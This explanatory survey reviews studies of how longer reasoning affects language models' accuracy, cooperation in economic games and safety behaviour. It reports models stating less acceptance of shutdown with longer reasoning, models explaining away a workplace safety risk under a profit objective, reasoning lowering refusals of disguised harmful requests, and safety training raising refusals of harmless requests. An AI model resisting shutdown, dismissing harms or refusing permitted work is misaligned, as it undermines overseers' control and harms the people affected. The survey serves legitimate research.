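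Comparing a model's long answers with its short ones can be misleading when the model chooses the length, because models write more about harder questions. Suppose a model answers easy questions in 1,000 tokens and gets 90% right, and answers hard ones in 10,000 tokens and gets 40% right. Its long answers are much less accurate, but if a limit of 1,000 tokens would lower its score on the hard questions to 20%, the longer reasoning is helping it answer them.

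*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) divided problems into an easier and a harder half. On the easier half, the model Qwen3-32B's short answers were right 75% of the time and its long ones 63%. On the harder half, its short answers were right 22% of the time and its long ones 45%. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, was more accurate with short answers in both halves. This division is crude, because the hardest problems in each half probably still draw the longest answers.

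Comparing several answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but an early mistake may itself make an answer longer, because the model keeps running into contradictions. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the length themselves, although telling a model to reason for longer may also change how it approaches the question.

### Gains on tasks with checkable answers

Longer reasoning usually helps on tasks with checkable answers, but the gain ranges from almost nothing to tens of percentage points. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of 180 spatial tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded at 35.0% of tasks at low effort and 50.6% at maximum effort, where it wrote 3.4 times as many tokens.

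Longer reasoning tends to improve accuracy only slightly when a model already does well. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Between the lowest and highest effort settings, GPT-5.5 improved from 95.0% to 95.6%, and the much weaker GPT-5 Nano improved from 77.0% to 84.3%. Grok 4.3 fell from 93.1% to 92.9%.

In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a test of particle-physics data analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort never scored more than 11% of what an expert analysis achieved. It averaged 36% at medium effort, 49% at high and 38% at maximum. These three averages may differ only by chance, because each level had just three sessions and the medium sessions ranged from 8% to 89%. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested the scientific judgement of agents that run experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the default performance of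 GPT-6 Astra only at its two highest settings, where it wrote 14 to 23 times as many tokens.

Longer reasoning can also hurt one model and help its successor. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents train other language models, GPT-5.1 Codex-Max did best at medium effort, but GPT-5.3 Codex did better at high effort. The older model wrote almost twice as many tokens at high effort as at medium, so it more often had to condense its earlier work to make room. The researchers believe this is why its scores fell.

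### Tasks built to make longer reasoning fail

*Inverse scaling* here means that performance gets worse as reasoning length increases. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for it in nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1. They varied reasoning length through budgets or effort settings. Separately, they sampled five answers to each question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length. Longer reasoning did not worsen performance on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so they built new tasks.

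The first task was to count objects in a question that also contained irrelevant statements about probabilities or a piece of Python code. For example, a model might have to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange. The answer was always two. As its assigned reasoning budget grew, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with the mathematical distractions, and to about 80% with the code. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and its accuracy with the code improved as it reasoned for longer.

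The largest drop was for DeepSeek R1, whose accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractions. But the drop appeared only when Gema and colleagues compared answers by their natural length, not when they assigned the length. Much of it may therefore occur because confused answers tend to be longer.

Some questions were trivial but worded to resemble a famous paradox. One gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. On these questions, o3 tended to apply the solution to the famous problem. It did better when extra distractions made the paradox harder to recognize, which suggests that familiar wording caused more of its errors than long reasoning did.

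The second task resembles the contests between simple rules and fitted models. The models predicted students' grades from facts such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours had the strongest correlation with actual grades, 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which were plausible but weaker predictors, and its predictions became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got consistently worse, while the other models had mixed results. The problem almost entirely disappeared when the models were given 8 or 16 examples of students and their grades.

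The third task used 200 logic puzzles in which a solver works out from clues who has which job or lives in which house. Longer answers to the same puzzle were less accurate, and in the longest ones the models kept testing guesses and doubting sound deductions. Results were mixed when the models were assigned reasoning budgets. Claude Opus 4's accuracy, for example, rose, fell and then recovered as its budget increased, so there is little evidence that length itself caused the errors.

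Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of safety-related questions. One set tests self-preservation, for example by telling the model that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, then asking whether it is okay with that. The share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget grew. It rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1. Most of the other safety results were flat or noisy.

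These are preferences stated in a multiple-choice test, not attempts to avoid shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its preference was real or simulated. One clear decline among 15 sets of questions does not establish a general tendency, but it shows that safety tests limited to short reasoning can miss answers that appear with longer reasoning.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026), a follow-up, compared answers that naturally varied in length on other benchmarks. Without distracting text, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two. When distracting text was added, longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark tested. This comparison can't show that length caused the errors either. The effort tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra used different tasks, so they don't show whether newer models still make the fruit-counting error.

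### Errors that change from run to run

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied what kinds of errors models make when they reason for longer. They split error into bias and variance, and measured variance by running one trained model on the same question many times rather than by fitting a model to different samples. If a model is run 30 times and gives the same wrong answer each time, its error is entirely bias. Much of the error is variance if the answers are scattered across several options. They called the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*.

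The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions. The share of error due to variance was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer. The difficulty of those questions could explain this, so they also split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The share was still higher in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

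The share of error due to variance can rise even when variance stays the same. Suppose a model's error is 0.40, with 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, so the share due to variance is 25%. If longer reasoning reduces the bias to 0.05 and leaves the variance unchanged, the share rises to 67%, even though the model is much more accurate and just as consistent. In the comparison within questions, accuracy was similar, so the higher share there probably does reflect more variance.

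When Hägele and colleagues assigned larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Longer answers have less consistent errors when the model chooses the length, but assigning more reasoning mostly makes errors more consistent. This suggests that models often write more because a question is hard for them.

In a simpler experiment that removed differences in difficulty, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The share of error due to variance rose with every step. Each step started from the result of the previous one, so small deviations could build up, as errors in a world model can.

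Averaging E of o4-mini's answers to science questions reduced the variance to about 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged. Spending extra computation on separate attempts can therefore make a model more consistent, but it won't correct a mistake that all the attempts share. Averaging is also impractical once an agent takes actions that it can't undo.

### Right answers that become wrong

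Average accuracy can rise with longer reasoning even though some answers get worse. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing to make two open-weight models reason for 500 to 16,000 tokens, and recorded when their answers changed. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 28.2% with 500 tokens and 53.8% with 8,000. Its score peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000.

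The study reports that from about 7,000 tokens, answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, but this doesn't fit its other figures. Each count is supposed to cover all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens. From 8,000 tokens, there are 43 changes to a right answer and 61 to a wrong one. That would be a net loss of 18 problems out of 60, or 30 percentage points, but accuracy rose by 1.1 points over the same range. The counts of changes to a wrong answer also increase with the starting budget, although a higher starting budget leaves fewer changes to count.

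The accuracy figures are also questionable. The experiment used a setting that should give one fixed answer to each problem at each budget, so the number of correct answers should change only by whole problems. But the decline after 12,000 tokens amounts to about half a problem, which is weak evidence that very long reasoning does harm.

Zhou and colleagues read 80 of the cases in which the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them, it had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer. In one, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, decided that it had counted too many, and changed the answer to 198. According to earlier research summarized in *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), solutions get long mainly because models keep revising their own work.

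Newer models also fail some tasks at higher effort that they pass at lower effort. *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests agents that use computers, ran the same 600 rounds at low and high effort. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34 rounds that it had failed at low effort and failed 12 that it had passed, a net gain of 3.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 gained 33 rounds and lost 23, a difference that could easily be chance. Across eight models and four benchmarks, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) also found that models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort but still failed some they had solved at lower effort. Two runs at the *same* effort can differ, so failing a task only at higher effort does not by itself show that longer reasoning caused the failure.

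### Questions without a settled answer

Tests with a known right answer can't show how longer reasoning affects a model under deep uncertainty. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tested this more directly. Seven models answered 45 questions under five different instructions, five times each, giving 7,875 responses. Fourteen questions were about arithmetic or probability. The other 31 were meant to have no settled answer, and included 20 forecasts of events without close precedents, nine questions about invented things and two strategic dilemmas. One forecast was about whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of all African trade by 2030.

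For these 31 questions, the only answer that counted as correct was "cannot be determined":

| Instruction | Share of answers choosing "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Reason in three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Reason in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about fifteen steps | 64.4% |
| Reason step by step with no limit | 62.1% |

On average, asking for reasoning lowered the score by 12.7 percentage points on the undetermined questions and by 1.7 points on the arithmetic and probability questions. A statistical model that allowed for differences between language models and between questions estimated the drop on undetermined questions at 17.3 points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). Bogdan had preregistered the prediction and required a drop of more than six points to confirm it.

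Most of the drop came from asking for any reasoning. The score fell by 10.6 points between a direct answer and up to three steps of reasoning, but by only another 2.1 points between three steps and fifteen. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about whether to reason than about how long.

The study also shows why the length of reasoning that models choose on their own is a poor guide to whether longer reasoning helps. When Bogdan compared responses by the number of sentences in their reasoning, longer reasoning seemed to help on the undetermined questions. Counting paragraphs instead reversed the result.

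The effect differed greatly between models. It was strong in three Qwen2.5 models. In the two frontier systems, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimates were about a third as large and too uncertain to be conclusive for either model alone. The effect was reversed in the smallest model, phi3.5. Bogdan did not test specialized reasoning models, such as o3 or DeepSeek R1. When the analysis allowed the effect of reasoning to differ from question to question, the overall probability that reasoning did more harm on the undetermined questions fell from nearly 100% to 93.5%, just below Bogdan's threshold of 95%.

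### Recognizing uncertainty and making a decision

A model that always chose "cannot be determined" would have scored 100% on the 31 undetermined questions. The test had no questions that looked unsettled but had a definite answer, so the score could reflect either good judgement or a general readiness to abstain.

In a small pilot, asking the model Mistral-7B for longer reasoning made it choose "cannot be determined" more often, which the study treats as better recognition of uncertainty. But at least one question in Bogdan's collection seems to have an answer. It defines a "fnobel" as a sequence in which each term a_{k+1} is at most a_k(1 + 1/k), and asks whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4, … is a fnobel of order 1. The definition mentions an order but never uses it, and the terms, which equal 2 − 1/k, satisfy the inequality for every k, so the answer appears to be yes.

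Another pilot question was whether a firm should commit to a shared standard for AI safety audits without knowing what other firms or the regulator would do. Mistral-7B always chose "cannot be determined" when it answered directly, and never did when told to reason. The firm must still commit or hold back, and the score doesn't show which would be better. Recognizing the uncertainty could help an agent choose a suitable decision rule, but the experiment didn't test whether direct answers lead to better choices.

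### Is learning about the evidence a cost?

Bogdan predicted the drop from a theorem about an agent that estimates an unknown quantity from a series of cues. The agent is also unsure of τ (tau), the overall precision of its evidence, and it learns about both from each cue. The theorem treats what the agent learns about the quantity from cue k as a benefit, I(k), and what it learns about τ as a drawback, C(k). C(k) measures how much further the cue is expected to move the agent's beliefs about τ from where they started. The agent should stop at the first cue for which C(k) is larger than I(k).

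The less the agent knows about τ, the more it learns about τ from each cue, so the penalty is higher and the agent stops sooner. If each cue also outweighs all the later ones combined, the agent makes the same choices as take-the-best.

The result depends on treating what the agent learns about τ as a cost. The theorem builds on *active inference*, a theory of how brains and other systems form beliefs and choose actions, but this cost is Bogdan's addition. Bogdan acknowledges that judging the agent by expected utility instead "would dissolve" the result.

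A calculation in Bogdan's model shows why. τ scales the precision of the agent's starting estimate and of every cue by the same factor, so it doesn't change the best estimate the agent gets by combining them. Each informative cue makes that estimate more accurate on average. If every cue is as precise as the starting estimate, the expected squared error after k cues is 1/(k + 1) of its original size. In one of Bogdan's simulations, the agent should stop after 5 of 30 cues. With equally precise cues, that would leave one-sixth of the original error, while using all 30 would leave one thirty-first. Stopping early would avoid the assumed penalty for continuing but leave an error about five times as large.

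Extra cues sometimes make real predictions worse, as they did in the contests between simple rules and fitted models. This happens when a forecaster has to estimate each cue's weight from limited data. The agent in the theorem doesn't have to estimate the weights, because it already knows the cues' relative precision.

The theorem also describes a language model's reasoning poorly, because Bogdan treats each reasoning step as a new cue. A model that writes another paragraph about the same question gets no new evidence, unlike a town that installs another rain gauge to learn about its climate. The paragraph may bring up something useful from the model's training or repeat an earlier mistake.

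Bogdan's account of the responses suggests a simpler explanation for the drop, in which the model mentions a plausible consideration, treats it as established in later steps, and ends with a confident answer. Something similar may have happened when Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades, since longer reasoning gave it more chances to bring in sleep and stress but no new data on how much they mattered.

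## Longer reasoning and choices that involve values

A choice is *value-relevant* when the right answer depends on the agent's aims or on other people's interests. An example is deciding whether to tell a company's board about a rise in workplace accidents, because workers, managers and shareholders have different things to lose. Counting fruit isn't value-relevant, since the answer is the same whatever anyone wants.

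When a choice involves values, longer reasoning can reveal a harm or a norm that a quick answer would have missed, but it can also produce a justification for setting one aside. A model that spends longer on the accident figures may find that they are doubling every quarter. It may also find that an investigation would cost money and that the total is still below a reporting threshold.

### Cooperation in one-off games

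Economists study cooperation using *social dilemmas*, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game in which four players start with 100 points each. Each player can keep the points or contribute them to a shared project, which doubles them and divides the total equally among the four. A player who contributes gets back 50 points, and each of the others gains 50. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points, but if nobody does, each stays at 100.

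GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 games when it answered directly. When the researchers made it write out its reasoning first, contributions fell steeply within five or six steps, and with 15 steps it contributed 33% of the time. In one five-step example, the final step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by 57.7%, although a model may treat such a request as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

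Li and Shirado then compared models with and without built-in reasoning in several games. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players can each keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double. In the dictator game, a player decides how many of 100 points to give a partner who has none and can't respond.

| Model | Contributed (public goods) | Cooperated (prisoner's dilemma) | Average share given (dictator) |
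|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 95% | 50% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20% | 16% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 96% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2% | 3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 3% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 100% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking on | 93% | 96% | 32% |

The Claude rows show the same model with reasoning off and on, and its cooperation hardly changed in the first two games. Each of the other pairs consists of two separately trained models, so the differences between them could come from training as well as from reasoning before each choice.

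Groups of four also played the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions without matching them. But GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

### A repeated game with rewards and punishments

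Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. Agents could also join a group whose members could spend more tokens to reward or punish one another.

Models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens per round on average. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2, and in more than half of their decisions they gave five tokens or fewer.

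The average contribution of o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning models become free-riders doesn't describe this model well. The high-effort figure comes from a single run in which the agents swung between contributing a lot and very little.

Although the o3-mini agents contributed more at higher reasoning effort, their average earnings fell from 43.7 tokens per round at low effort to 41.5 at medium and 37.0 at high. They would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Earnings probably fell because the agents' ratio of punishments to rewards rose, and each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

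### Selfish aims or a reading of the task

Neither study gave the models a goal, so the models had to infer one. A prompt about points and simultaneous decisions looks like a game theory exercise, where the textbook answer is often to defect. A model that defects may therefore be trying to solve the exercise correctly rather than acting selfishly.

The dictator game helps separate these explanations, because a player who cares only about their own points gives nothing. On average, o1 gave away 42% of its points, even though it cooperated in only 16% of prisoner's dilemmas. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, but it gave away 28%, so neither model was simply maximizing its own score. They may have defected in the other games because they expected their partners to defect. Still, all four reasoning versions gave less than their counterparts, so they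 were somewhat more self-interested even without a strategic reason to be.

The models' written explanations also suggest a game-theoretic interpretation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that agents whose cooperation collapsed were 32 percentage points more likely to appeal to a Nash equilibrium than agents whose cooperation grew.

The reasons cooperative models gave weren't always unselfish either. Llama 3.3's reasons for contributing all 20 tokens included maximizing its own payoff and the possibility that other agents would reward it. But in a group of seven, a contributor gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token contributed. Better reasoning could correct the payoff error and remove the cooperation that depended on it, without changing the model's aims.

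*SODE* (2026), a study of social behaviour in language-model agents, tested the effect of framing more directly. The researchers added a reminder to think about the long run but left the payoffs and rules unchanged. A reasoning model then cooperated more, and more steadily, with generous partners, while a model without reasoning training showed little systematic change. Some of the earlier defection therefore seems to have come from a short-sighted reading of the task. But cooperating with a generous partner also raises the model's own long-run payoff, so the result isn't evidence of concern for the partner.

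### Newer models in social dilemmas

Experiments on newer models do not show a general collapse in cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presented a 20-round prisoner's dilemma as a choice between two investment projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time, GPT-5.2 54% and Gemini 3 52%. The older models without built-in reasoning ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5.

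The newer models were also selective, cooperating 91% of the time with partners programmed to be generous and 18% of the time with partners programmed to exploit them. In another game, where cooperating was each player's best choice whatever the partner did, the newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so only about 60% of the time. The older models' mistakes in such an easy case suggest that their choices in the prisoner's dilemma were not based on a good understanding of the payoffs.

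The last round of a repeated game can help show why a model cooperates, because its partner can no longer retaliate. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 mostly cooperated if its partner had a good reputation. A model that cooperates for 19 rounds and then defects was probably cooperating to raise its own score. One that keeps cooperating may care about its partner, or it may not have taken into account that the game was ending.

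*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the two models tested with thinking both on and off, switching it on changed cooperation by two percentage points or less. DeepSeek-R1 was slightly more cooperative than DeepSeek-V3, the reverse of what Li and Shirado found.

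In this study Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, even though Gemini 3 had often cooperated in the last round of the investment game. The partners, payoffs and wording all differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. A model's behaviour in one version of a social dilemma is weak evidence of a stable aim.

### Recognizing a harm

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when a model combines information from different parts of a text. On average, between 40% and 60% of responses to these requests were safe, compared with 95–100% when the text stated the harmful request openly.

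For the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the researchers report that the share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. The 27.0% doesn't fit their other figures. At low effort, 72% of responses were safe with the shortest of three text lengths and 12% with the longest, so a simple average over the three lengths would be at least 28% even if no responses were safe with the middle length. The direction of the effect is still clear, because the share rose from 12% to 40% and then 63% with the longest texts, and from 72% to 91% and then 92% with the shortest.

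To find out why, Fu and colleagues classified the written reasoning of a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b:

| Effort | Safe response | Failed to recognize the harm | Gave a warning but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from cases where the model would otherwise have missed the harm. The models could usually piece together a harmless request of the same form, so they weren't simply failing to understand the text. This is the clearest evidence that longer reasoning can lead a model to consider a relevant harm, although written reasoning may not show everything that affects the model's answer.

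The study counted a response as safe unless an automated judge decided that it fully carried out the harmful request, so incomplete answers also counted as safe. The effort test didn't measure whether the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

### Explaining a risk away

A model can also recognize a risk and then argue that it doesn't matter. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight reasoning models the role of an assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model reviewed a document with an ambiguous warning sign. In one document, workplace incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below a threshold.

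In some trials, the instructions also made maximizing profitability the model's primary objective. They included a warning against missing serious risks and no request to hide anything. Even so, the models accepted the reassurance and took no action 6.8 percentage points more often. They recommended telling the board in 60.5% of cases, compared with 74.4% without that objective.

The risk appeared in over 99% of the models' reasoning traces, with or without the profit objective. But with the objective, the models used financial arguments to dismiss the risk in 36.1% of traces, up from 24.2%, and to support reporting it in 46.1%, down from 56.0%. In a follow-up with four of the models, an equally forceful instruction to prioritize safety barely changed their judgements.

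These traces show models writing justifications, but they can't show that the reasoning caused the decisions. A small preliminary test that varied reasoning effort points the other way. At low and default effort, the profit objective made o4-mini about 20 percentage points more likely to dismiss a risk, but at high effort the difference was only three points. This suggests that the objective acts through a quick, shallow judgement that deeper reasoning can override.

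The test had only ten trials for each combination of settings, and So gives no corresponding figure for Grok 3 Mini, the other susceptible model tested. The three models that resisted the profit objective in the main experiment still resisted it at every effort level. A more cautious answer isn't always better, since So deliberately chose cases on which competent reviewers could disagree.

### The "alignment collapse" study

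Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* that alignment gets worse as reasoning gets longer. However, their main measure has little to do with values, because it is the share of accuracy on mathematics and logic problems that a model loses when the researchers add irrelevant text or place the problem in an unrelated scenario.

On AIME mathematics problems wrapped in a scenario, Qwen3-14B lost 9% of its accuracy with no reasoning and 33% with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. But reasoning still helped overall:

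| Reasoning limit | Original problems | Problems wrapped in a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 28.8% |
| 2,048 tokens | 40.0% | 31.7% |
| 4,096 tokens | 49.2% | 32.9% |

The model was more accurate on both the original and the altered problems when it reasoned for longer. The proportional loss grew because accuracy rose much faster on the original problems.

The study's refusal tests are more relevant to values. Models refused plainly harmful requests at least 99.6% of the time, whether or not they reasoned. When the researchers disguised the requests, models usually refused less often if they reasoned. In the six comparisons that switched reasoning on and off in the same model, the refusal rate was 6 to 35 percentage points lower with reasoning on. These comparisons used only two settings, so they don't show whether refusals decline steadily as reasoning gets longer.

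Wu and colleagues blame what they call attention dilution, in which the model pays less attention to the original request as its chain of reasoning grows. Reasoning may also help a model understand a disguised request, which would make it better able to answer.

### Comparing the results

The following table includes only comparisons of a single model using different amounts of reasoning, ordered roughly from the most harmful effect of reasoning to the most helpful.

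| Model | Measure | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Contributes in a public goods game | 96% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | Refuses one type of disguised harmful request | 92% | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Contributes in a public goods game | 99% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperates across ten games | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates across ten games | 39.8% | 39.3% |
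| o3-mini | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | 9.3 | 12.6 |
| o4-mini | Extra dismissals of risk under a profit objective | 20 points | 3 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | Responds safely when it must infer the harm | 27% | 80% |

The models' starting scores explain part of the pattern. GPT-4o, Qwen3-8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already gave the cooperative or cautious answer more than 90% of the time, so reasoning had much more room to lower their scores than to raise them. gpt-oss-120b started low and had much more room to rise. Starting scores can't explain everything, because Claude Haiku 4.5's score could have moved far in either direction but hardly changed.

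The tasks also differ in what further reasoning can find. A quick answer is likely to miss a harmful purpose spread across a long text, and further reasoning can find it. A one-off public goods game has no hidden harm, and the prompt gives all the payoffs. The most obvious thing left to work out is that a player gets a higher payoff by keeping the points.

Training could also matter. OpenAI, which released gpt-oss, developed *deliberative alignment*, which trains models to reason about safety policies before they answer. Its models may have learned to use extra reasoning to check requests, while Qwen3 may have learned to use it mainly to solve problems. Neither study of refusals tested this explanation. In the inverse-scaling study, the effect of longer reasoning on stated attitudes to shutdown also depended on the model.

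### Training to reason and reasoning for longer

Switching reasoning on makes a model reason before it chooses. Replacing GPT-4o with o1 also changes the training, which can alter the model's answers even when it reasons very little. Many claims about "reasoning models" do not separate these two effects.

Differences in training seem to matter more for cooperation. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's and Google's models both became more capable over this period, so better reasoning doesn't consistently raise or lower cooperation. The study ran only one trial per combination for the largest models, but it ran hundreds of trials on each of the smaller models compared here.

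de Melo and colleagues also reduced the reasoning budgets of their newer models. These models still did better than the older generation in the game where cooperation was always best, which suggests that they had gained some of the ability in training. The researchers point out that a proper test would vary the reasoning budget of one fixed model in small steps.

Training specifically for safety has large effects, but it can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Fu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with two versions that other researchers had trained to be safer. The share of safe responses to inferred harms rose from 34% to 55% in one version and 82% in the other. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 36% and 41%.

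In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied how small models learn safety reasoning from examples written by stronger ones, using seven teachers and six students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The students learned to write the reasoning but sometimes still gave unsafe answers, and a more capable teacher didn't always produce a safer student. For many requests that a student first answered unsafely, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe.

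The unsafe answers tended to resemble the original model's internal processing more closely than the safe ones did. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore sampled eight answers and chose the one least like the original model. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three safety tests, but it lowered performance on school mathematics by 7.6% and on general knowledge by 11.4%. The extra computation at the time of the choice went into comparing several answers instead of lengthening one, and it made up for some of what training had missed.

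### Effort levels in system cards

A *system card* describes how a developer tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort, not maximum effort. That result measures how well the model ran the business, not whether it treated customers or suppliers fairly.

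Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5.1, regressed slightly on overall misaligned behaviour in an automated audit. A comparison between two models can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of different training. To separate them, a developer would have to run the same audit on one model at every effort setting and report how often the model showed each kind of misbehaviour and how often it refused harmless requests.

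## How an agent can decide when to stop planning

An effort setting fixes the maximum length of a model's reasoning before anyone knows how hard the question is. An agent could instead decide as it goes whether more planning is worthwhile. The theory of how to do this starts from a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which states that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility.

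### Good's theorem

Suppose a town can build a large dam or a small one and gives a dry climate a probability of 40%. These invented payoffs are in millions of dollars:

| Project | Dry (40%) | Wet (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 100 | 20 | 52 |
| Small dam | 30 | 60 | 48 |

If the town chooses now, it builds the large dam. But it can first read a free study that predicts the climate correctly 80% of the time. The study has a 44% chance of predicting a dry climate, in which case the large dam is worth 78.2. If the study predicts a wet climate, the small dam is worth 55.7 and the large one only 31.4. Reading the study first is therefore worth 0.44 × 78.2 + 0.56 × 55.7 = 65.6, which is 13.6 more than choosing now.

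The proof compares this with ignoring the study. A town that builds the large dam whatever the study predicts gets 78.2 or 31.4, which average out to the original 52. Choosing the better dam after each prediction can only match or improve on that. For any set of predictions e and actions a,

Σ P(e) · max over a of E[U(a) | e] ≥ max over a of Σ P(e) · E[U(a) | e]

The left side is the value of choosing after the prediction, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Schwarz notes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The two sides are equal when the same action is best after every prediction.

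Planning compute produces no new observations, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* extends the theorem to an agent that only thinks, provided the agent trusts its future beliefs. This means that if it found out now that further thought would leave it 70% confident of something, it would become 70% confident immediately. An agent that meets this condition doesn't expect further thought to lower its utility, as long as the thinking uses no time or other resources.

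A planner that uses its highest estimate without correcting it doesn't meet the condition, because the optimizer's curse makes that estimate too high on average. The planner has to shrink its estimates first, which requires knowing how noisy they are.

### Where the assumptions fail

Good's theorem is about expected utility calculated from the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the town believes the study is right 80% of the time, but its true accuracy is q. Following its predictions is then worth 24 + 52q on average. The town gets 50 if q is 50% and 39.6 if q is 30%, compared with 52 without the study. The study helps only if q is above about 54%, but the town calculates a gain of 13.6 whatever q is.

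The theorem also requires precise probabilities. Suppose a town knows that 90% of years are dry, and a new instrument gives one of two readings whose relation to rainfall nobody knows. Without the instrument, the town predicts a dry year and is right 90% of the time. After either reading, the probability of a dry year could be anything from 0 to 100%, an effect statisticians call *dilation*. A town that guards against the worst case will guess at random and be right half the time. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes dilation and concludes that ignoring the information works much better in such cases.

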